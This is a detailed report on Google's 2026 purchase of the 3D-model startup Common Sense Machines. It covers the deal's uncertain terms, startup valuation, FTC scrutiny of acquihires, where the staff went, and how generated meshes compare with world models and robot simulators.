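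Zhu and colleagues tested the second stage on a public set of 200 objects, using an F-score, which measures how much of the generated surface and the true surface lie close to each other. For individual parts, CubePart scored 0.743 out of 1, and the best rival, OmniPart, scored 0.630. For complete objects, the two were almost equal. CubePart started from the true overall shape in this test, while two of the four rivals were given only a picture, so the comparison with those two is uneven.

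CubePart sometimes mixes up left and right, drops a part from a complicated object or lets neighbouring parts overlap. It produces only rigid parts, which suit a chest or a car, but a character with bending elbows still needs skinning weights. Zhu and colleagues did not test Image-to-Kit, and CSM had published no comparable scores for it.

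## January 2026: the sale and its terms

The Information was the first to report that Google had bought CSM. A Google spokesperson confirmed the purchase and said it had closed that week but did not give the price, according to GMT8 Press' *Google acquires 3D image generation startup Common Sense Machines*. Neither company appears to have published the terms.

The exact closing date is also unknown. The Decoder placed the sale in the same week as Google's deal with Hume AI, a startup that makes voice models. Wired reported the Hume deal on Thursday 22 January, according to PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*. Alphabet therefore probably bought CSM in the week beginning 19 January.

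Gunderson Dettmer, CSM's law firm, provided the other first-hand confirmation. In a notice posted on 27 January, it called the deal an "acquisition by Google", and it would have known if the deal had been a licence or a mass hiring. The notice gives no price or closing date. It names 13 lawyers who covered mergers, licensing, executive pay, tax, regulation, employment and data privacy. Almost any sale of a software company involves those subjects, so the list reveals little about the terms.

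Two other details have weaker support. The figure of about 12 employees is an estimate from LinkedIn, which counts the people whose profiles name a company as their employer. The only source for the team's move to DeepMind is The Information's report. The move is plausible, since Kulkarni had worked there, but neither the law firm's notice nor the published summary of the spokesperson's remarks mentions it.

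An unsigned web article, *Google Bolsters Gemini with 3D Imaging, Emotional Voice AI, and Japan Investment*, makes much more specific claims. It describes CSM as a five-person startup with $12 million in seed funding. It also claims that Google expects CSM's technology to give Gemini, its main family of AI models, up to 30 per cent fewer visual errors and 25 per cent better consistency between video frames, and to cut the training data needed for robotics and augmented-reality simulation by roughly 40 per cent.

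No known statement by Google or CSM supports any of these numbers. The article covers the same deals in the same order as PYMNTS's *Google Accelerates AI Deals to Strengthen Gemini in Media and Voice*, which gave no percentages and suggested only that the technology "could reduce hallucination in visual outputs." The article's other details are also unreliable. It puts the total funding of Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup, at ¥2.5 billion (less than $20 million), while The Decoder reports that the company is worth $2.5 billion.

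### The $15 million valuation

The Information reported that CSM's last valuation, as distinct from its sale price, was $15 million, according to Ben's Bites' *Google acquires Common Sense Machines*. GMT8 Press reports that CSM had raised $10 million from Andreessen Horowitz and other investors.

A private startup has no share price on a stock exchange. Its valuation comes from its latest sale of new shares to investors, and equals the price they paid per share multiplied by the number of shares. A pre-money valuation counts only the shares that existed before the new investment. A post-money valuation includes the new shares, so it is higher by the amount invested, $I$:

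$$V_{\text{post}} = V_{\text{pre}} + I$$

The new investors own a fraction $I / V_{\text{post}}$ of the company.

The published accounts do not specify whether the $15 million valuation was pre-money or post-money. If CSM raised the whole $10 million at once, a post-money valuation would mean that the company was worth $5 million before the investment and that the investors received two thirds of it. A pre-money valuation would mean that it was worth $25 million afterwards and that they received 40 per cent.

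Both shares would be unusually high for one early investment, since founders commonly sell around a fifth of their company. The $10 million is more likely the total from several rounds, because CSM's backers invested at different times. For example, a last round of $3 million at a post-money valuation of $15 million would have given the new investors 20 per cent.

The valuation has no published date either, so it may be older than Cube. Even a recent valuation would be a poor guide to the price, because investors buying a minority stake and a company buying the whole business want different things. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, notes that the chip company Groq raised money at a valuation of $7 billion in October 2025. By the end of that year, Nvidia had agreed to pay $20 billion, nearly three times as much, for a licence and key staff. The same multiple would put CSM at about $43 million.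 But Groq was in great demand, and a startup that is running out of money can sell for less than its investors put in.

The price would not show who profited, either. Startup investors usually hold preferred shares, which let them choose between getting their money back first and taking their percentage of the sale. CSM's terms are private, but suppose its investors had put in $10 million for 40 per cent of the company, on the usual terms:

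| Sale price | Investors receive | Founders and staff receive |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $8 million | nothing |
| $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $30 million | $12 million | $18 million |

In a $20 million sale, the investors would take their money back rather than 40 per cent of the price, which would be only $8 million. Buyers also often offer staff separate pay for staying, which may not count as part of the price, so founders can do well from a sale even if their shares are worth nothing.

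### What official filings could reveal

As a public company, Alphabet has to disclose acquisitions large enough to matter to its shareholders, but it can report smaller ones as a group. Evans lists Alphabet's $4.75 billion purchase of Intersect, a data-centre power company, among the deals at the end of 2025. A $43 million purchase would be less than 1 per cent of that. If Alphabet's 2026 accounts did not mention CSM, readers could conclude only that the purchase was small by Alphabet's standards, as it would be at $5 million or $200 million.

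US competition law has a more precise cut-off. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large enough merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait before completing it. As Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees* explains, the minimum deal size that applies is the one in force when the deal closes. For the CSM sale, that was the FTC's 2025 figure of $126.4 million, because the 2026 figure of $133.9 million took effect only on 17 February, according to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026).

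Even if Google did not file a notification, CSM could have cost more than the minimum deal size for filing, because there is also a test based on the size of the companies. According to Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*, a deal of up to $535.5 million generally requires notification only if one party has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million. (These are the February figures, and the January ones were slightly lower.) Alphabet easily passes, but CSM had raised about $10 million and probably fell short, so Google could have paid several hundred million dollars for it without having to file.

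There is no sign that it paid anything close to that much. Even if the companies had filed a notification, the public might not know, because the agencies keep these filings confidential. They usually make a deal public at this stage only when they agree to end the waiting period early.

### Google's other startup deals

An **acquihire** often means the purchase of a company mainly for its staff. In a newer arrangement, the **licensing-and-hiring deal**, a company licenses a startup's technology and hires its key people without buying the startup. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) calls this a "reverse acquihire", though many people use "acquihire" for both.

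Google's deal with Hume AI was the second kind. Google received non-exclusive rights to some of Hume's technology for recognising emotion in voices. Hume's chief executive, Alan Cowen, and about seven engineers moved to DeepMind to work on Gemini's voice features. Cowen has a doctorate in psychology, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026).

Google bought only a minority stake in Sakana AI and hired none of its staff. The Decoder names two Sakana founders, both of whom had worked at Google. One of them, Llion Jones, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer. Sakana planned to combine Google's models with its own research tools and to build products with Google for banks and government agencies.

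In May 2026, DeepMind agreed to pay about $100 million to license Contextual AI's technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers, including chief executive Douwe Kiela. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) attributes these details to people familiar with the matter who were not authorised to speak for either company.

The largest sum came up in August, when Business Insider, citing four people, reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026). Mechanize, a San Francisco startup of about 35 people, builds simulated workplaces and grading systems that AI companies use to train and test agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes the proposal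 as a non-exclusive licence combined with hiring, and links it to the weakness of Google's coding agents compared with those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Business Insider reported in September that Google had completed the deal, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Mechanize's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu had joined DeepMind in August, and more than ten engineers reportedly went too. The article gives no final price. Mechanize had raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation earlier in the year, so the sum under discussion was at least three times that, much as with Groq.

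| Startup | Form of deal | Reported price | Reported moves to DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSM | outright purchase | none | team of about 12 |
| Hume AI | non-exclusive licence and hiring | none | chief executive and about 7 engineers |
| Sakana AI | minority investment | none | none |
| Contextual AI | licence and hiring | about $100 million | more than 20 researchers, including the chief executive |
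| Mechanize | non-exclusive licence and hiring | over $1.5 billion in talks | co-founder and more than 10 engineers |

These prices do not help to estimate CSM's. Contextual's was up to $5 million for each researcher who moved, which would put the price of CSM, with its dozen people, at up to $60 million. The sum discussed for Mechanize was about $43 million per employee, which would put CSM's price at more than $500 million. Both sums also included a licence, and nobody has published how much of the money was for that.

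### Investors, staff and customers

In an outright purchase, the buyer pays the shareholders, and the investors normally leave with their share of the money. In a licensing-and-hiring deal, the buyer pays the startup, which still belongs to its shareholders and has to decide how to use the money. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* gives the example of Inflection AI, which licensed its models to Microsoft for $620 million and used the money to pay off its investors. Microsoft paid another $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the employees Microsoft had hired. After an investment like the one in Sakana, the earlier investors generally stay and own a smaller percentage of a company that has more money.

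Employees are more likely to be left behind in a licensing deal, because the buyer chooses whom to hire. When Amazon made such a deal with the startup Adept in 2024, the founders and about 66 per cent of the staff left for Amazon, according to American Action Forum. Mechanize kept operating under a new chief executive, with perhaps two thirds of its staff. The buyer of a whole company can also decline to keep some employees, but the reports on CSM don't mention anyone who was left behind.

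A licensing deal is usually safer for customers than an acquisition. Hume kept selling its products and expected $100 million in revenue in 2026. Because its licence to Google was non-exclusive, it could offer the same technology to Google's competitors. The risk is that the product stops improving once its designers have left. For Cube's customers, the risk was that Google now owned their supplier and could shut down the service.

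A buyer of a company's shares gets the company with all its contracts and debts, while a buyer of selected assets can leave some of those behind. Gunderson Dettmer called the deal an "acquisition," which could mean either, so it is unclear which obligations to Cube's users passed to Google.

### The FTC's interest in acquihires

Two FTC officials criticised talent deals in the week before the CSM sale. On 15 January, Commissioner Mark Meador warned companies against using "creative deal structures" to avoid notifying antitrust agencies. He added that the FTC could examine a talent deal even if the companies had not filed for review, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The next day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Bloomberg Television that the agency was beginning to check that such deals were "not an attempt to get around" merger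 review, as Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) reports.

According to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), the FTC is concerned that companies may be structuring acquisitions as a licence and some job offers to avoid having to report them. It is also concerned about competition, because a large company can weaken a young rival by hiring its best people, even if the rival continues to exist as a company.

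The companies involved often believe that these deals fall outside the notification rules, as Ferguson acknowledged to MLex (2026) in June. Their position is reasonable, because engineers are free to change employers and a non-exclusive licence leaves the startup with its technology. Hume, with its projected revenue, is a fairly good example of a company that could still compete. The argument is weaker for a startup whose main asset was a small research team that has just left.

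According to PYMNTS, Chairman Ferguson partly blamed aggressive enforcement under President Biden for encouraging companies to find other ways of getting talent and technology. But concern about deal structures predates the AI boom. WilmerHale notes that Rohit Chopra raised it in 2021, when he was an FTC commissioner.

The FTC's language became stronger over the following months. In March, its top antitrust official said reverse acquihires appeared designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). In June, Ferguson told MLex that the agency had become better at finding these deals before they closed and was studying whether its existing powers were sufficient.

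*AI Acquihires Under Fire*, Mondaq's republished version of the Mintz article, notes that Ferguson offered no single rule for when a talent deal becomes a reportable acquisition. There had been little guidance or litigation on AI deals of this kind.

Google bought CSM openly, unlike in the deals the officials were describing. If the price was anywhere near the company's last valuation, Google had no notification duty to avoid. That may be one reason why CSM, the smallest of the four startups Google hired from, was the only one it bought outright.

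Avoiding review does not fully explain the other deals, though. The $100 million Contextual deal was below the $133.9 million threshold in force by May. Buying the whole company might have cost enough to cross it, but Google may also not have wanted Contextual's customers, contracts and remaining staff.

### Buying people or buying technology

The outright purchase seems to support the view that Google wanted CSM's technology. Google could have hired only Kulkarni and a few colleagues, as it did with Hume, but it bought the company. The purchase would normally include CSM's source code, trained models and data. The data may have been valuable if CSM had kept customers' 3D models and their choices among alternative spins, though it is unclear how far CSM's terms would have let Google use them.

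PYMNTS makes a more general technological case, arguing that building stable 3D objects from a few pictures is a step towards world models and that CSM's methods could help with robot simulation, augmented reality and video. These uses are sensible and match what CSM had been trying to do since 2020, but PYMNTS cites no Google plan to use CSM's models for any of them.

Alphabet's purchase of the whole company is also consistent with an acquihire. If a buyer wants nearly everyone at a very small company, a licensing deal would leave behind a company with investors but almost no employees. Those investors may demand payment or sue, as Microsoft's $30 million agreement with Inflection suggests. Buying their shares avoids that dispute.

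The state of CSM's technology also makes it more likely that the deal was an acquihire. By late 2025, free models were nearly as good as Cube or better, and buying CSM did not give Google ownership of the Tencent model used in parts of Cube. Google already had experience with 3D generation from DreamFusion.

The staff would have been harder to replace. About a dozen people had built Cube and kept it competitive with much larger companies' models, and Kulkarni had previously worked at DeepMind. In all four deals that gave Google a startup's technology, it also took on some or all of the startup's staff.

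Despite that pattern, the technology could still have been useful to Google. Engineers work faster with code they already know, and because Google owned the code, the team could continue its work at DeepMind without a dispute over trade secrets. Most of the evidence suggests that Google bought CSM mainly for the team, with the technology as a useful addition. The most likely exceptions are Image-to-Kit and the unpublished models behind it, which Google may have wanted for their own sake because CSM was early in generating objects as separate parts.

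## February to December 2026: what followed the sale

Neither Google nor CSM appears to have announced what would happen to Cube after the sale. There is no known shutdown notice, deadline for downloading files or change to the terms of service. There is also no firm evidence that Cube kept running through 2026.

### Cube and its customers

Gunderson Dettmer described Cube in the present tense when it announced the sale in late January. Common Sense Machines' developer documentation page *Text to 3D* was still online on 9 March and didn't mention a closure, but such pages can stay up long after a company has shut down the servers they describe.

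Software directories are weaker evidence. Radiance Fields' entry *Common Sense Machines (CSM)*, marked as updated in July 2026, lists 17 employees and a free plan, and describes CSM as a venture-backed company that is recruiting. The entry doesn't mention Google, so its editors may have missed the sale and could easily have missed the end of the product too.

In May, Lane's *Common Sense Machines (csm)* still listed CSM's programming interface, which let other companies' software send jobs to Cube. Lane also writes that Cube gained a one-click tool for models made of separate parts in early 2026. If that is right, work on Cube continued around the time of the sale. But CSM already offered automatic assembly of parts by July 2025, so Lane may have the date wrong.

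Few people were visiting the website by spring. *Best CSM Alternatives & Competitors 2026* estimates that it had 12,400 visits in April, down 61.6 per cent, while Meshy's had 18.1 million. If the fall is from the month before, CSM had about 32,000 visits in March. Outside estimates for such small sites are rough, and people also visit the websites of products that have closed.

The sale did not by itself change who owned the models customers had already made. Paying customers owned theirs, and the Creative Commons licence on models from the free plan cannot be withdrawn from people who already hold copies. Downloaded models can be opened in Blender without CSM. Customers whose only copy was on CSM's servers could lose it, because owning a model does not oblige anyone else to keep storing it.

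Developers had more to lose than individual artists. In May 2025, Common Sense Machines included access to its programming interface in every plan, even the free one, so a hobbyist could have built an app that depended on Cube. If Google switched off the interface, that app would stop generating models until its developer connected it to a rival service.

One of CSM's business partners, 3D Cloud, makes digital catalogues for furniture and home improvement companies. It had announced that working with CSM would cut the time to create 3D content by at least half. If Cube closed, products already in the catalogues would stay there, but 3D Cloud would need another generator for new ones. It is unclear whether the partnership continued after the sale.

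### Where the staff went

The Information had reported that the whole team was moving to DeepMind, and at least one senior employee did. By March 2026, Reuben Feinman, formerly CSM's lead deep learning scientist, listed "Research Scientist at Google DeepMind" as a current job on a personal website.

Feinman's older job history is also one of the best public descriptions of CSM's technology. Feinman, in *Work Experience*, lists three projects at the company:

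- diffusion transformers that generated 3D objects from pictures or text
- language models that generated 3D objects as a series of tokens, the small units in which such models normally write text
- image diffusion models that made several views of an object at once, for textures and interactive editing

TRELLIS and Hunyuan3D also combine diffusion with transformers, so by 2025 CSM was probably working on much the same kind of generator as its strongest free rivals. The token work is more suggestive. CSM's Precision retopology may have generated meshes face by face in this way, though Feinman does not connect the project with any product.

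Kulkarni's present job is less certain, since no public statement from Kulkarni or Google seems to confirm a position at DeepMind. Kleiman-Weiner was still an assistant professor at the University of Washington in July, running a laboratory and recruiting doctoral students. A part-time role at Google is possible, since professors sometimes work for companies, but a full-time one is unlikely.

The team may also have moved again. In August, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, stepped aside in a reshuffle that returned some DeepMind teams to the main Google organisation, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*. No report identifies which group the former CSM staff were in by then.

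Google DeepMind was seeking people with these skills before CSM's staff joined. In a job advertisement from December 2025, it sought researchers in 3D computer vision, spatial representations and generative models to study how spatial data could be combined with language models. In another advertisement, for work on "GenMedia 3D", it sought experience with video generation, world models or large transformers. Feinman's listed projects fit both jobs well. The advertisements support the view that Google bought CSM largely for its staff, and suggest that the staff joined existing projects.

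### 3D objects in Google's products

Google does not seem to have released a successor to Cube. In early November 2026, the model menu on Google DeepMind's website listed Nano Banana for images, Veo for video, Lyria for music and Genie for interactive worlds, but no model for 3D objects. The menu would not necessarily include a 3D feature built into Gemini or into a shopping page, so this rules out only a prominent, separate product.

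Google could plausibly use CSM's skills in online shopping because it was already doing similar work there. Henzler, a researcher who also contributed to Veo, worked from 2022 to 2025 on AI-generated spins of products in Google Search. These let shoppers see a shoe from all sides and are similar to the spins Cube used to build its meshes. The project began more than three years before the sale, so seeing these spins in Search today is poor evidence of CSM's influence.

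Placing a virtual sofa in a living room requires more than the spinning view that is enough for looking at a shoe. Android XR, Google's operating system for headsets and smart glasses, has to draw a slightly different view for each eye, update both as the wearer moves, and hide the part of the sofa behind a real table. A mesh makes this straightforward, so CSM's technology would be useful there, though Google has not announced that use.

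### Genie 3: a world without meshes

DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025, five months before Google bought CSM. *A talk on world models* summarises Genie 3 as letting the user type a sentence and walk around the resulting world in real time. Google later opened a research preview called Project Genie. According to Fortune (2026), it predicts how its photorealistic environments change in response to the user's actions.

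Genie 3 generates video one frame at a time. In outline, such a model draws each new frame from the distribution

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t,\; a_1, \dots, a_t,\; c)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_t$ are the frames so far, $a_1$ to $a_t$ are the user's actions and $c$ is the text. If the user presses the key for "forward", the model generates what the camera would probably see a moment later. That picture then becomes part of the history for the next one.

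A wooden chest in this world exists only in the pictures and in whatever the network retains from them. It has no vertices, UV map or separate lid, so there is no mesh to export to Unity. A user could record a walk around the chest and fit a NeRF to the video, but the shape could be distorted, as it can with other generated views.

Consistency is difficult for the same reason. A game engine stores the chest's position as three numbers, which stay the same while the player is in another room. Genie has to redraw the chest from memory when the player comes back. In *How Google DeepMind is researching the next Frontier of AI for Gemini*, Hadsell (2026), DeepMind's vice president of research, presented worlds that "respond and remember" as one of three directions for its research.

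Small errors can also build up while the chest is in view. Suppose the model misplaces it by another tenth of a pixel in each frame, at 24 frames a second. After a minute, or 1,440 frames, the errors would typically add up to about 4 pixels ($0.1 \times \sqrt{1440}$) if their directions were random, or 144 pixels if they all pointed the same way. A good model can use earlier frames to correct these errors, which don't arise in an engine.

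Meshes have an even greater advantage in editing. An artist can make the chest 10 centimetres wider by moving some vertices, without changing anything else. A Genie user can change the description, but may get a different chest in a different room.

An engine calculates a falling crate's path from its mass and the forces on it, so a designer can double the mass or turn off gravity. Genie has learned from video how crates usually fall. It can imitate things that are hard to program, such as splashing water or cloth in the wind, but its user can't set values such as mass or gravity, or be sure that the crate will land at the right moment.

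Genie saves a lot of work at the start. An artist or a generator would have to make hundreds of assets for a forest in a storm, while Genie makes the scene from one sentence. But its computing costs continue for as long as anyone plays, because a large network has to produce every frame. Twenty minutes at 24 frames a second requires 28,800 frames for each player. In August 2025, a Cube subscriber paid $2.40 once for a textured chest with a light mesh, and a phone could then draw it for any number of players at almost no cost.

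Some researchers still expect world models to win. Vincent Sitzmann, an assistant professor at MIT, argues that they skip intermediate steps such as 3D reconstruction and solve a much more general problem directly (Woods, 2026, *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*). If Sitzmann is right, CSM's expertise in meshes will lose much of its value, but its staff's experience with diffusion and transformers will not. His argument is strongest when the final product is a picture and weaker when software needs a reliable record of where things are.

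The two approaches can also work together. CSM's 2024 diffusion renderer generated video from an explicit 3D scene, and DeepMind could similarly use a 3D scene to keep Genie's worlds consistent. There is no public evidence that it has done so or that anyone from CSM has worked on Genie.

### What a robot needs from a 3D object

Kanishka Rao, a principal software engineer at DeepMind, explained to Rogers in *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots* that a backflip is easier for a robot than cooking eggs. To do a backflip, the robot has to understand its own body, but to cook eggs it has to understand the world. Simulating a kitchen requires accurate models of thousands of objects, while simulating a backflip requires an accurate model of one robot and a floor.

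Cube could make the shapes, but a mesh made from a picture lacks much of what a physics simulator needs. The most basic gap is the object's true size, and an error there spreads to other quantities. If every length is too large by a factor $s$ and the simulator assumes the right density, the mass is too large by $s^3$. The torque needed to start lifting a flat, uniform lid on its hinge is

$$\tau = m g \frac{L}{2}$$

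where $m$ is the lid's mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $L$ is the distance from the hinge to the front edge. Both $m$ and $L$ are wrong, so the torque is too large by $s^4$. For a lid weighing 4 kilograms and measuring 50 centimetres from back to front, it should be 9.8 newton-metres. A model that is 10 per cent too large needs 14.4, or 46 per cent more, and a robot trained on it would throw the real lid open.

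A mesh shows only an object's outside, even when its size is exactly right. A closed chest might be empty or full of books, and a grey cube might be steel or painted foam, so someone has to supply the mass or software has to guess it from the material.

Friction is just as hard to see. To hold an object of mass $m$ between two fingers, a gripper has to press from each side with a force of at least

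$$N = \frac{m g}{2\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. A half-kilogram metal part with a coefficient of 0.5 needs 4.9 newtons. If a film of oil reduces the coefficient to 0.2, it needs 12.3. A robot that has practised only on the dry part will drop the oily one, though the two might look identical in a photograph.

Moving parts also need joints. Image-to-Kit could make a lid as a separate piece, but a simulator needs the hinge's position, range of motion and stiffness too. If the collision shape is a single convex solid around an open chest, it fills in the space where the robot is supposed to reach.

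Engineers don't always need exact values for an object's mass, friction and size. They often vary these at random during training, so that the robot learns a grip that works across the whole range. Generated objects suit this approach, because many different chests with roughly right properties may teach a robot more than one perfectly accurate chest. But the range has to include the real object's values, and a very wide range tends to make the robot slow and cautious.

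The commentary *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* goes further, arguing that conventional simulators can grow only at a limited rate and that generated environments seem more flexible for training robots. A generated video can show many more unusual situations than engineers could build by hand, but it does not include measured contact forces or exact object positions, and training often depends on both. For that reason, CommonSim-1, CSM's 2022 model, supplied position labels with its images.

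### Gemini Robotics and Intrinsic

Google's robotics work expanded in 2026, but no known source connects any of it with CSM. *Alphabet-owned robotics software company Intrinsic joins Google* (Szkutak, 2026) reports that Alphabet moved Intrinsic, its industrial robotics company, into Google on 25 February. Google said the move was meant to make AI-based robots easier for businesses to build and run. Intrinsic, which Alphabet founded in 2021, said it would remain a distinct group while working closely with DeepMind.

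In *Intrinsic joining Google*, a forum post for robotics developers, the company also promised to keep supporting open-source projects, including the simulator Gazebo. A Gazebo model can record mass, friction and joints for each moving part, so Intrinsic's customers would benefit from a tool that produced such models from photographs. Former CSM staff would be well placed to build one, but Intrinsic has not announced one.

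DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes three models. One turns camera images and instructions into movements and can control an entire humanoid robot. Another plans tasks that last several minutes and checks whether each step has worked. The third, a smaller model, runs on the robot itself and can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

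The robots were much better at some tasks than others. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects these success rates from Google's charts:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | picking up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | picking up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | picking up from the floor | 45.7% |
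| Apollo humanoid, SharpaWave hands | unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo humanoid, SharpaWave hands | screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo humanoid, SharpaWave hands | closing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | general pick and place | 74.2% |

Screwing in a light bulb depends on fine contact because the threads must first be lined up, whereas in unscrewing they are already engaged. A mesh made from a photograph would be little help in practising this, since the photograph barely shows the thread. It would also be little help with a plastic bag, which has no fixed shape.

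Parada credits more than 200 people by name, and Kulkarni, Kleiman-Weiner and Feinman are not among them. Reports of the sale name few other CSM employees, so some of them could be on the list. The announcement does not mention CSM or how much of the robots' training took place in simulation.

On 10 November, DeepMind followed with Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, but accounts of the results differ. *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* (Dotson, 2026) reports success rates between 30 and 100 per cent. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the same figures as an improvement over the earlier baseline. If so, a robot that used to succeed 40 per cent of the time would now succeed 52 to 80 per cent of the time.

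The best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, with a 96 per cent success rate. Gemini Robotics ER tracked the overall job while version 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. According to 凤凰网, Google did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how fast they worked or how long the trial lasted.

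The uncertainty in the robots' success rate depends on the number of attempts. If they succeeded 24 times out of 25, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 80 to 99 per cent. With 960 successes out of 1,000, it runs from about 95 to 97 per cent. The rate also depends on what Google counted as a success. If it counted each bracket separately and a container needed ten, the robots would fill only about two thirds ($0.96^{10}$) of the containers without a mistake.

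This trial is not a natural use for CSM's technology, because a carmaker normally has exact digital designs of its own brackets and can load them into a simulator instead of guessing their shapes from pictures. Homes are a better fit, because nobody has a digital design for every mug and toy in them.

### Two similar purchases

Two other companies bought small simulation or robotics startups later in the year. On 21 July, World Labs (2026) announced it was buying SceniX, a robotics company. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, founded World Labs in 2024 to build AI that understands 3D space, and the company has raised roughly $1 billion, according to Fortune. World Labs expects progress in robotics to come from combining world models and learned simulation with feedback from real machines. It did not disclose the price and said it would describe SceniX's technology later.

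On 22 October, the electric carmaker Rivian announced its purchase of Third Dimension AI, a startup closer to CSM in size. It had 15 employees and had raised $7 million, according to *Rivian buys Third Dimension AI to simulate real-world driving scenes* (Dina, 2026). Rivian did not disclose the terms either. The team joined Rivian's autonomy and AI group, led by James Philbin, to turn camera footage from real roads into 3D scenes for training and testing self-driving software.

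Engineers can then move the cameras, shift other vehicles and change the weather. If a cyclist swerved in front of a Rivian on a dry afternoon, they can replay the swerve at night in the rain. Philbin told TechCrunch that Rivian receives more than 400,000 driving sequences a day. Tolga Kart, one of the startup's founders, said that older simulators built on game engines still look different from real roads.

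Third Dimension AI's method is closer to CSM's original real-to-sim plan than to Cube, because it starts with recordings of an actual place instead of a single picture. Rivian already had such recordings and a use for the scenes before it bought the company. Google has robots, headsets and a shopping service that could each use CSM's skills, but it has not publicly assigned the team to any of them.
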